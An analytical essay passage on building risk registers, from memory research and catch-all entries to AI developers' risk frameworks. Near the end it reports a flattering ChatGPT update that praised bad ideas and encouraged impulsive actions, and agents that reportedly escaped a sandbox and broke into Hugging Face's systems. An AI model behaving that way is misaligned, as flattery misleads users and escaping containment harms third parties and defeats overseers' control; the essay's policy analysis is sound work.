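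In 1968 Norman Slamecka asked people to learn a list of words and then recall as many as they could. Those he gave part of the list as a reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who got no reminder. Psychologists call this part-list cuing. In the same year John Brown found the effect with general knowledge. When he asked people to name the states of the US, those who first saw 25 of the names recalled fewer of the other 25.

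Brown's version is closer to a risk compiler's work because people had known the states for years. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The words on the page may come to mind repeatedly and block the others, or they may disrupt the order in which a person normally searches their memory. Someone who goes through the states from west to east, for example, will lose their place if they have to keep checking an alphabetical list. The second explanation fits the finding that people often recall the missing words once the experimenter takes the list away.

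The effect is usually modest, and it has exceptions. A partial list can help people who have lost touch with the material, for instance after a long delay. When the material falls into categories, a single word may bring back a whole forgotten category, though many words from one category make the rest of it harder to recall. Remembering a state's name is also easier than thinking of a new hazard, and a memory experiment can't show how people would deal with a danger they had never heard of.

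Even so, the results suggest that when governments update their registers, officials who send specialists last year's entries and ask what is missing may make it harder for them to think of new hazards. Officials could first ask specialists to list hazards on a blank page, which takes almost no extra effort. They could then show them the register's headings, such as "animal diseases", as reminders of areas they had forgotten, and share the old entries only at the end, to remove duplicates.

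## Allowing for hazards nobody has listed

Even specialists who start from a blank page will miss some hazards, so compilers need ways to allow for them. They can add an entry for everything else, estimate how much is missing, revise the list by fixed rules, or pay for protection that doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

### An entry for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category adds one more triplet to the set. If the analysts have described N scenarios, number N + 1 stands for all the others:

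R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N + 1

This makes the set complete, but only by definition. The analysts still need a likelihood and a loss for something they can't describe. They can use experience to set an upper limit on the likelihood. If no unlisted event has happened in n years, the annual probability of one is unlikely to exceed 3/n, because anything more likely would have had at least a 95% chance of happening by now. For similar reactors that have run for a combined 3,000 years without an unlisted accident, the limit is 1 in 1,000 per reactor each year. For a country with 100 years of good records and no unlisted event, the limit is 3% a year, which rules out very little. Analysts can't use experience to limit the loss, because the worst unlisted hazard probably hasn't happened yet.

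The extra entry still makes the calculated risk more accurate. In the Icelandic volcano example, leaving out the largest eruption made the chance of losing more than £5 billion appear to be zero. An "other" entry with a likelihood of even 0.5% would have prevented that. Compilers should calculate this likelihood from past surprises if they can, because people who guess will probably put it too low, as they did with "all other problems" in the experiment on cars that won't start.

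Very broad entries are also politically attractive. In evidence to the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in 2021, David Blagden, a lecturer in international security, cited the entry "instability overseas" in the UK's 2015 assessment. Almost any foreign crisis fits that description, so nobody can accuse officials of having missed one, but the entry doesn't help a planner choose between crises. He made a similar point about "terrorism", which can mean the murder of one soldier or a nuclear attack on a city.

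An "other" entry for unlisted hazards is broader than any other entry, so it doesn't belong on a risk matrix, where it would draw attention away from specific hazards such as floods. It is more useful printed below the total likelihood of the listed hazards, so that readers don't mistake that total for the whole risk.

### Ord's numbers for the unforeseen

Toby Ord did this in *The Precipice*, where he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

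| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total, including natural pandemics** | **1 in 6** |

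"Other" seems to cover dangers that people have already described, such as a permanent tyranny or advanced nanotechnology, while "unforeseen" covers those that nobody has described. The two categories together come to about 5%, nearly a third of the total, and the estimate for unforeseen risks alone is over 30 times the estimate for nuclear war.

Ord argues that if the leading scientists of 1930 had listed the existential risks of the following century, they would have missed most of the ones in his book, because nobody had yet invented nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or computers. A more recent example is "mirror bacteria", which somebody might one day build from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise them. Hardly any list of global catastrophic risks from 2020 mentions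 mirror bacteria.

These examples show that the category isn't empty, but they don't give a probability. One way to estimate it is to count past cases. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI make three major new dangers in about 80 years, or 3.75 a century. If each new danger has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the century, the total is about 3.7%, close to Ord's 1 in 30. But the 1% is a guess, and replacing it with the lowest and highest of Ord's own estimates for the three, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, gives totals of 0.4% and 33%.

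He warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the figure for unforeseen risks could be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The calculation above suggests that even this range is too narrow.

Humanity's record of surviving natural hazards covers even the ones nobody has named. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that our species would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting this long if the annual chance of extinction from natural causes were above 1 in 87,000. That puts the combined risk of extinction from all natural hazards, listed or not, below about 1 in 870 a century. No such record exists for technologies that are a few decades old, so the large allowance for human-caused surprises is reasonable even though the exact figure is not well supported.

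### From a list of diseases to "Disease X"

The history of the World Health Organization's priority disease list suggests that catch-all entries work better in a narrower field. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO asked experts which diseases most needed research on vaccines, drugs and tests. In December 2015 they named a handful, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah virus and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS, and put Zika in a second group of serious but less urgent diseases. Less than two months later, the WHO declared an international emergency over birth defects and nerve disorders in areas where Zika was spreading.

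Zika had joined the WHO's main list of priority diseases by January 2017. The 2018 revision added "Disease X", meaning a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect humans. The WHO wanted to encourage research that would be useful whatever the next disease was, such as work on vaccine technology that can be adapted quickly.

In the same year, Amesh Adalja and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University criticised the use of lists more generally in *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, which drew on a literature review and interviews with more than 120 experts. They thought that preparations relied too heavily on past outbreaks and old biological weapons programmes, and that pathogens tend to stay on a list once added. They started instead from the traits and conditions a microbe would need to cause a global catastrophe. It would probably spread through the air, be contagious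 before symptoms appeared or while they were mild, and reach a population with no immunity and no good treatment. It would not have to kill a high proportion of those infected. They considered RNA viruses the most likely type because they mutate quickly.

Covid-19 fitted this description closely. A list can still help with a disease that isn't on it, because related diseases may be. The WHO's list already included two from the same family as Covid-19. American researchers had studied the virus behind one of them, MERS, and worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape that immune systems need to recognise. They applied this to the new virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a trial vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome.

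In 2024 the WHO moved to assessing pathogens by family. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. For the more dangerous families they proposed "prototype" pathogens. Researchers study a prototype in depth so that they can apply what they learn to its relatives, as they applied research on MERS to Covid-19. This approach covers unknown members of known families, but it is less useful against a virus from an unstudied family or one engineered to behave unlike its relatives.

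In its 2026 guide, the UK government calls the pandemic entry in its risk register "Disease X" and expects health and care services to face extra demand for several years. In an earlier online edition, the Cabinet Office gave the scenario a hospitalisation rate, a death rate and an emergency stage of at least nine months. Planners need such figures to decide, for example, how much oxygen to order, but the figures also limit what the entry covers. A disease like HIV, which people can carry for years before becoming ill, would look nothing like this scenario.

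The entry is unclear about how the disease spreads. The Cabinet Office described it as a respiratory pandemic "with an unassumed transmission route", although "respiratory" already suggests one. In its 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office says that its approach now includes all five routes of transmission. These are probably the five that the UK Health Security Agency uses as themes in its assessment: respiratory, contact, gastrointestinal, blood and sexual contact, and carriers such as mosquitoes. One scenario can't represent all five, because measures that work against one route may not work against another. Masks, for example, would do little against a disease spread by mosquitoes. A short scenario for each route would fill the gap better than a more general name.

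"Disease X" is useful mainly because biologists know that any pathogen must get into the body, multiply and spread to somebody else, so doctors can prepare to interrupt each step. An entry called "Technology X" would be less useful because unknown technologies don't share a set of steps that people could prepare to interrupt.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

If two teams search for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many hazards both have missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

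Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards that exist, its 40 must be two thirds of the total, which is therefore 60:

N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different hazards between them, so an estimated total of about 60 leaves about 10 on neither list. With numbers this small, chance could easily move the estimate anywhere between 50 and 70, so the number of hazards missing from both lists could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

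The formula assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other hazard to be found by the second team. But real teams read the same books and remember the same disasters, so they tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones. The table shows what happens when each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 30 well-known hazards and a 10% chance of finding each of 70 obscure ones.

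| | Hazards that exist | Each team finds | Both teams find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Obscure | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **34** | **25** |

The formula gives (34 × 34) / 25, or about 46. Since the teams have found 43 hazards between them, they would conclude that only about 3 were missing, when in fact 57 are. The teams in this example never spoke to each other, so keeping them apart doesn't solve the problem. Choosing people with different training, such as engineers for one team and historians for the other, helps more. But if the teams specialise so much that their lists hardly overlap, the estimate will be too high.

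Someone also has to decide which entries match. If one team writes "cyber attack on the grid" and the other writes "national power outage", a strict reader counts two hazards and a generous reader counts one. In the first example, reducing the matches from 20 to 15 raises the estimated total from 60 to 80.

This method can go badly wrong with published lists. Sepasspour's eight global catastrophic risks and Stauffer and colleagues' ten have about three in common: nuclear weapons, pandemics and volcanoes. The formula gives (8 × 10) / 3, or about 27 risks, of which 12 are on neither list. But Stauffer and colleagues deliberately stopped at ten, and their respondents chose from an inventory with no entries for AI or climate change. These limits partly explain the low overlap, so the 12 missing risks may not exist.

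### The chance that the next emergency is a new kind

The Good-Turing rule needs only one list, a record of past events. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a country has had 50 emergencies and 6 of them were of a kind that happened only once. The chance that the next one is of a new kind is about

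6 / 50 = 12%

Six of the 50 emergencies are unlike any of the others, so one removed at random has a 12% chance of being unlike the 49 that remain. The rule treats the next emergency as if it were the one removed, and so gives it a 12% chance of being a new kind. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. If the chance is 12% each time, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten emergencies is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. A finance ministry might find that figure a better argument for a general reserve than a warning about unknown unknowns.

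The result depends on what counts as a kind. The rule gives zero if officials sort the 50 emergencies into "weather", "disease", "accident" and "attack", because none of these will have happened only once, and 100% if they treat every event as unique. They should fix the categories beforehand according to which plan applies, so that a new kind of emergency means one without a plan. The rule also doesn't estimate the size of the next new kind, which could be a swarm of drones over an airport or the end of civilisation.

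The rule's main assumption is that future emergencies come from the same mix as past ones, but new technology changes that mix. A record that ended in 1940 could not have included a nuclear accident, however long it was, and the kinds of event it recorded only once would have given no sign that one was coming. When inventors add dangers faster than before, the rule gives too low a figure. Officials can check for this by applying the rule to the first 25 emergencies and counting how many new kinds appeared in the next 25. If there were far more than predicted, the mix is changing, and they should treat 12% as a minimum.

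### Where people have used these methods

No government seems to have published either estimate for its risk register. Software engineers have done something similar since the early 1990s, using capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain undetected after several people have reviewed a program.

Nada Shebl and colleagues ran a test similar to the two-team one in English hospitals in 2009, though to check reliability rather than to estimate a total. Two teams each listed 50 things that could go wrong when staff gave patients two particular antibiotics, but only about a sixth of the failures appeared on both lists. The capture-recapture formula would put the total well above 100. Both teams were trained staff studying a familiar task in the same organisation, so two teams compiling a national register might agree even less.

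Virologists have gone furthest in estimating how many hazards remain unlisted. Mark Woolhouse and colleagues plotted discoveries since 1901 of viruses that infect humans and estimated in 2008 that between 38 and 562 species were still undiscovered. In 2013, Simon Anthony and colleagues reported finding 55 viruses in repeated samples from a species of fruit bat in Bangladesh. They estimated that the species carried 58, using a method related to the Good-Turing rule, and multiplied that by the 5,486 known species of mammal to get about 320,000 viruses. The estimate for the bat is much more reliable than the total for mammals, which assumes that every species carries 58 viruses and shares none of them with another species.

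Viruses suit these methods because the same virus can turn up in many samples and a laboratory can tell whether two samples match. Hazards on a register have neither advantage. A compiler should still run the two-team test, which takes little extra work once the teams exist, and treat the estimate as a minimum. Low overlap between the teams' lists clearly shows that the search should continue, but the lists may also overlap heavily just because the teams think alike.

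### How nuclear analysts treat what they left out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, addresses incomplete lists in NUREG-1855, guidance first published in 2009. NUREG-1855 separates uncertainty about numbers and models from "completeness uncertainty", which concerns sources of risk missing from the analysis. It divides these omissions into those the analysts know about and those they don't.

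Analysts can manage the omissions they know about. Suppose a nuclear plant's risk analysis leaves out earthquakes. The analysts can make the worst-case assumption that every earthquake above a certain strength damages the reactor core. If such earthquakes happen once in 200,000 years at that site and the limit for all core damage is once in 10,000 years, they account for at most a twentieth of the limit, and the analysts may be able to leave them out safely. If they happen once in 5,000 years, the worst-case estimate exceeds the limit, so the analysts need a proper model of earthquake damage. They can also restrict how the analysis is used, for instance by not using it to justify any change that would make the plant weaker in an earthquake.

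The NRC accepts that no calculation can deal with omissions that nobody recognises. It relies on safety margins, monitoring of how plants perform, and defence in depth, which is the use of several independent layers of protection so that an unforeseen event causes an accident only if all of them fail. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. The operators kept the core covered with water using pumps meant for other jobs.

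Layers of protection can fail together if one event can affect them all. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The backup generators were meant to be a separate layer, but the tsunami it caused flooded most of them, and three reactors melted down.

A national register could easily adopt the distinction. The UK's "risks under review" are known omissions, so officials could give each one a worst-case figure and check whether the total matters. Only unrecognised hazards would then depend entirely on general preparations.

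### Rules for revising the list

Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which is based on interviews with twelve civil servants and was submitted to the Lords inquiry, argues that the UK assessment relies too much on recent events. His examples include volcanic ash and disinformation, which officials added to the assessment after each had caused damage. They added disinformation in 2020, after false claims about 5G had led people to attack phone masts.

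The UK government added seven risks in 2026. It names an event that prompted two of them. The last column of the table gives a similar earlier event for each of the other five.

| New risk | Event the government cites | Similar event elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | Global IT outage, July 2024 | |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector | |
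| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | None | Attackers cripple a Danish hosting company, 2023 |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | None | Fire in a South Korean government data centre, 2025 |
| Interference in democracy | None | Romania annuls a presidential vote, 2024 |
| Cyber attack on police systems | None | Hackers steal Dutch officers' contact details, 2024 |
| Accidental damage to the gas network | None | Pipeline explosion in Belgium kills 24, 2004 |

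(The government's guide describes the police entry as disruption to the criminal justice system. The two are presumably the same, because there would otherwise be eight new risks.)

The seven risks added to the register in 2026 suggest that officials are good at extending categories they know. Five of the seven concern computers, which the register already covered. On a generous reading, officials foresaw five of the seven, since no such disaster in the UK had forced them to act, and that is better than their record with ash and disinformation. But all five had precedents abroad, and the Cabinet Office announced the entry on democracy a week after the government's new measures against interference, so the policy may have led to the entry. Simon Harwood of Cranfield University told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that officials had no robust process for finding hazards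 that nobody knew about, and the 2026 additions are consistent with that.

Written triggers would make revision depend less on disasters at home. Officials could reopen the list whenever

- a disaster or near miss happens abroad that could also happen in the UK
- another country adds a hazard that the UK register lacks
- an emergency or exercise doesn't match any entry
- a technology reaches a milestone that somebody named in advance.

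The last trigger is for hazards like mirror bacteria. The scientists who warned about them thought building them would take at least ten years, so the bacteria would fail the UK's five-year test. Officials could record them as "too far off" and promise to look again when a laboratory makes a working mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. This only works for dangers that somebody has already described, but it stops officials from forgetting them.

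Officials should publish rejected and deleted entries where possible. Few volcanologists could have known when officials dropped aviation disruption in 2009. In 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that it had removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less, so anyone who thinks this is a mistake can challenge the reasoning. Officials may have to keep rejected entries about attacks secret, because a list of attacks that the government has decided not to prepare for would help an attacker.

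People outside government have no obvious way to propose a risk, since under the 2019 rules departments presented the case for one. Berry (2026), in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, reports that she and three other MPs wrote to a minister and the chairs of two committees. They wanted the register to include risks from the UK's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on. In February 2026, an MP asked about adding scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk, but he did not say whether anybody had assessed the scenarios.

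A better process would let anyone submit a hazard with a plausible mechanism and some evidence, and would require officials to publish a decision within, say, six months. Companies would use it to draw attention to hazards that their products guard against, so proposers should have to declare their interests. Hilton also recommends "red teams", groups assigned to attack the official assessment, and cites Switzerland, where the government sends the whole assessment to an academic institute for a second opinion. The institute would probably find more than members of the public would, because it can see the classified entries.

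### Protection that doesn't depend on the cause

The philosopher Karim Jebari argued in *Existential Risks* (2015) that better lists may not help against a hazard that gives no warning. He points out that standard decision theory starts from a fixed set of possible outcomes, so it can't deal with an extinction event that nobody has thought of. Engineers face a smaller version of the same problem. They build a bridge to carry several times the expected load, partly in case they have overlooked something, and they don't need a probability for each thing they overlooked.

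Jebari proposes the same approach for humanity. His main example is an isolated, self-sufficient underground refuge. People would live in it all the time, in shifts, because a disaster might come without warning. Such a barrier would protect some survivors against a range of disasters, including some that nobody has foreseen. He also discusses the psychological strain of living there. Common-consequence planning follows similar reasoning but assumes there is still a functioning country outside.

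One objection to paying for protection against unlisted hazards is that nobody can decide how much it is worth. Suppose that a refuge would save humanity in 1 of every 20 unforeseen extinction events. If the chance of such an event this century is 1 in 100, the refuge has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving humanity. If the chance of an event is 1 in 10,000, that falls to 1 in 200,000. A minister choosing between the refuge and better asteroid telescopes would need to know how likely such an event is, and no evidence can settle that. The argument for a refuge also supports a base on Mars, a seed bank or a fleet of submarines, and it doesn't show which is best.

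No one can fully test the protection either. Engineers can measure how long a refuge keeps out germs or how well its inhabitants are doing after a year, but they can't expose it to a hazard they haven't imagined. Some hazards would defeat a refuge, such as a hostile AI system that searched for survivors. Nick Beckstead, who examined refuges in the same year, thought they would be decisive in only a few scenarios. He noted that submarines, existing shelters and remote peoples already provide some of the same protection.

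The objection is strong against an expensive measure that guards only against unknown hazards, but weaker when the measure also works against listed ones, because a planner can then rank it by those benefits and treat any protection against unlisted hazards as a bonus. A refuge would help in an engineered pandemic, and reducing a society's vulnerabilities, such as its reliance on a few crops, would help in many disasters. On this basis, most governments would fund food reserves and disease surveillance long before they built a refuge.

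Planners can partly test whether general measures would help against an unlisted hazard. They hide one hazard on the list, choose general measures using the rest, and then check whether those measures would have helped against the hidden one. If they hid pandemics from the six UK risks compared earlier, the other five would still lead them to pay for hospital capacity and cover for absent staff, but not for vaccine research. The test probably makes general measures look better than they are, since known hazards may have more in common with one another than with unlisted ones.

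## Risk lists for advanced AI systems

AI developers use risk lists to decide what to test before they release a model. A developer chooses a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Staff then test each new model against the thresholds. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach its highest threshold for cyber attacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had that threshold only because cyber attacks were on its list.

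The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, so the more detailed lists of AI risks come from researchers, the European Union and AI developers.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The broadest of these lists is a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere built by combining other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe their method in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), which they have since updated.

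The first search for the MIT AI Risk Repository produced 17,288 records. Its researchers used software that learns from reviewers' choices and predicts which remaining records are worth reading, and stopped after screening 7,945. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified, so the March 2026 edition draws on 74 documents. It contains 1,725 risks, compared with just over 700 in the early edition that MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* describes. About 200 of the additions came in one update, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

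The number of different dangers is much smaller than 1,725, because if ten documents each mention leaks of private data, the database has ten entries for them.

Slattery and colleagues sort the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

| Question | Answers, as a share of the risks they could classify |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system 42%, people 38%, both or unclear 21% |
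| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does it happen? | After release 62%, before release 13%, both or unclear 25% |

The AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, the way people interact with AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of the AI system itself. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, job losses and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals.

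The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, or a third, and individual documents cover between 1 and 20. The average share has barely changed since the 2024 edition, when it was 34% of 23 subdomains, although the number of documents has grown from 43 to 74. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

A low figure can be reasonable, since someone writing about chatbots has little reason to discuss weapons. But the figure may also overstate how much the documents cover. Slattery and colleagues built the 24 subdomains from the same kind of lists that they then measured, so a danger that every list misses doesn't lower any list's figure.

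Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the subdomains in their database as a checklist when reviewing a design. This is sensible, and a developer could do it in an afternoon. The database has no estimates of likelihood or severity, so developers can't use it to decide which risks to test first. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether people outside their team would put a new risk in the same category.

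### Identifying risks under the EU Code of Practice

The EU starts from a much shorter list and adds a duty to look for risks that are not on it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

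Developers who sign this chapter must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers must also search for other risks in three steps. First, they compile a list of candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Developers should draw on what they know about the model and on incidents involving similar models. Next, they examine features of each candidate, such as how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could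 reverse it, and whether it comes from the model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use. Finally, they decide which candidates are systemic risks.

Suppose a developer finds that some users have stopped seeing friends because they prefer talking to its model. This is a candidate systemic risk under public health. The developer would ask how many users are affected, whether they recover when they stop using the model, and whether the model tends to encourage this behaviour. If it decides the risk is systemic, it has to write scenarios, estimate likelihood and severity, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

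This is better than adding an "other" entry to a list, because somebody has to do the search and record the result. But developers decide for themselves whether a candidate risk counts, and each one they accept gives them more work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian rules, has only four categories, which match the EU's four. OpenAI may have identified further risks in confidential reports on particular models.

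The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can easily check whether a developer has assessed the four specified risks, but they will find it much harder to prove that the developer should have found a fifth risk, unless the harm has already happened or another developer has reported the same risk.

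### What the developers track

OpenAI first published its own list in December 2023, in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The list has four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research.

The company replaced this list in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets five criteria:

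1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
2. Tests can measure the abilities that would make it possible.
3. It is severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It is new, in that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right.

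Dangers that could cause severe harm but don't meet all five criteria can become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The table compares this list with the lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in force at the end of 2025, and doesn't cover their later revisions.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
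| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | Under study, no threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| A model that evades human control | Research only | Safety case required at a threshold for AI research | Exploratory thresholds |
| Manipulation | Removed | No threshold | Threshold |

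The three companies largely agree on biological weapons and AI research, and disagree most about manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk list in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own, because it thought a model could do severe harm by changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic had considered highly persuasive models but decided it didn't understand the danger well enough to make commitments about it.

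OpenAI said it made this decision because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to respond too but argues that this doesn't excuse the developer.

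The first reason is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote in 2023, when it described the highest level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest and called this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. A model with that ability could surely do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The 2025 decision makes more sense as a judgement that such a model was unlikely or that nobody could test for it, but OpenAI didn't present it that way.

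The company moved nuclear weapons to its research category because the important information is classified, so it can't fully study the danger by itself. A government laboratory may be the right body to assess it. The company also pointed out that anyone building a bomb would need material that is very hard to get, which makes the danger less likely.

OpenAI also split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while "long-range autonomy" (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and a model's ability to survive and copy itself became Research Categories. Anthropic had done something similar in 2024, when it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a threshold and used autonomy as a trigger for further tests.

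Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two risk lists. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as a way of applying it to legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold for inclusion, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also restores manipulation as a category because the EU's list includes it. OpenAI has not yet defined risk levels for manipulation, because it considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

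### "Unknown unknowns" in 2023 and after

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It made a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", or new categories of catastrophic risk, one of the framework's five main elements. It promised to follow research, watch for unexpected misuse and regularly consider whether to add a category.

The 2025 framework has no separate section on this. OpenAI instead describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside experts. It says it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something important. It then uses the five criteria to decide how to classify a danger.

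OpenAI explains its decisions better under the newer approach. An outsider who disagrees with its decision about persuasion can argue that it misapplied a particular criterion, which nobody could do with the four categories of 2023. The list also includes partly understood dangers, under the Research Categories, much as British officials keep a list of risks under review.

A developer can apply criteria only to dangers that somebody has already proposed. OpenAI may still search for new dangers as hard as before, but it no longer makes that search a main element of its framework, so outsiders have less basis for holding it accountable. Requiring that a danger be measurable also makes new dangers harder to include, because researchers usually need time to develop a test. A developer could fix this with little effort by publishing each year the dangers it considered and the criterion each one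 failed.

### The flattering model

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it far too eager to please. The updated model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said in May that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It admitted that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It has since added such tests and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

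None of the three Tracked Categories covered this model's tendency to agree with what people already thought. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's persuasion levels concerned a model's power to change people's minds. The nearest subdomain in the MIT taxonomy is overreliance and unsafe use. Under the EU Code, the tendency would have been a candidate risk to public health, though a developer might have judged it too minor to count as systemic.

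OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, but none of the tests that could stop a release checked for it.

The harm could have been severe by OpenAI's own definition. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If a model stayed in use for a year and led just 1 in 100,000 of them to grave injury, for example by encouraging them to stop taking medicine, that would be

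500,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 5,000 people

The rate is invented, and nobody has shown that the three-day release did anything like it. But the example shows how a small effect on each user can add up to thousands of injuries without any single incident looking like a catastrophe.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This time the danger was on OpenAI's list. The company tracked cybersecurity risks, and in its 2025 framework it had specifically warned about models that could bypass a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) or its monitoring. It wrote that a model with this ability and long-range autonomy could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

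Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered these safeguards.

Fortune (2026) reports an earlier dispute about this rule. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold in February, safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which this one had not demonstrated. The agents in July reportedly operated by themselves for days, so that defence would be much harder to use again.

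The dispute points to a flaw in the list's design. OpenAI made a safeguard in a Tracked Category depend on an ability in a Research Category, but had set no threshold for that ability. OpenAI could therefore say the condition had not been met, and outsiders had no agreed test to prove it wrong. A compiler who makes one entry depend on another should check that both have a measurable trigger.

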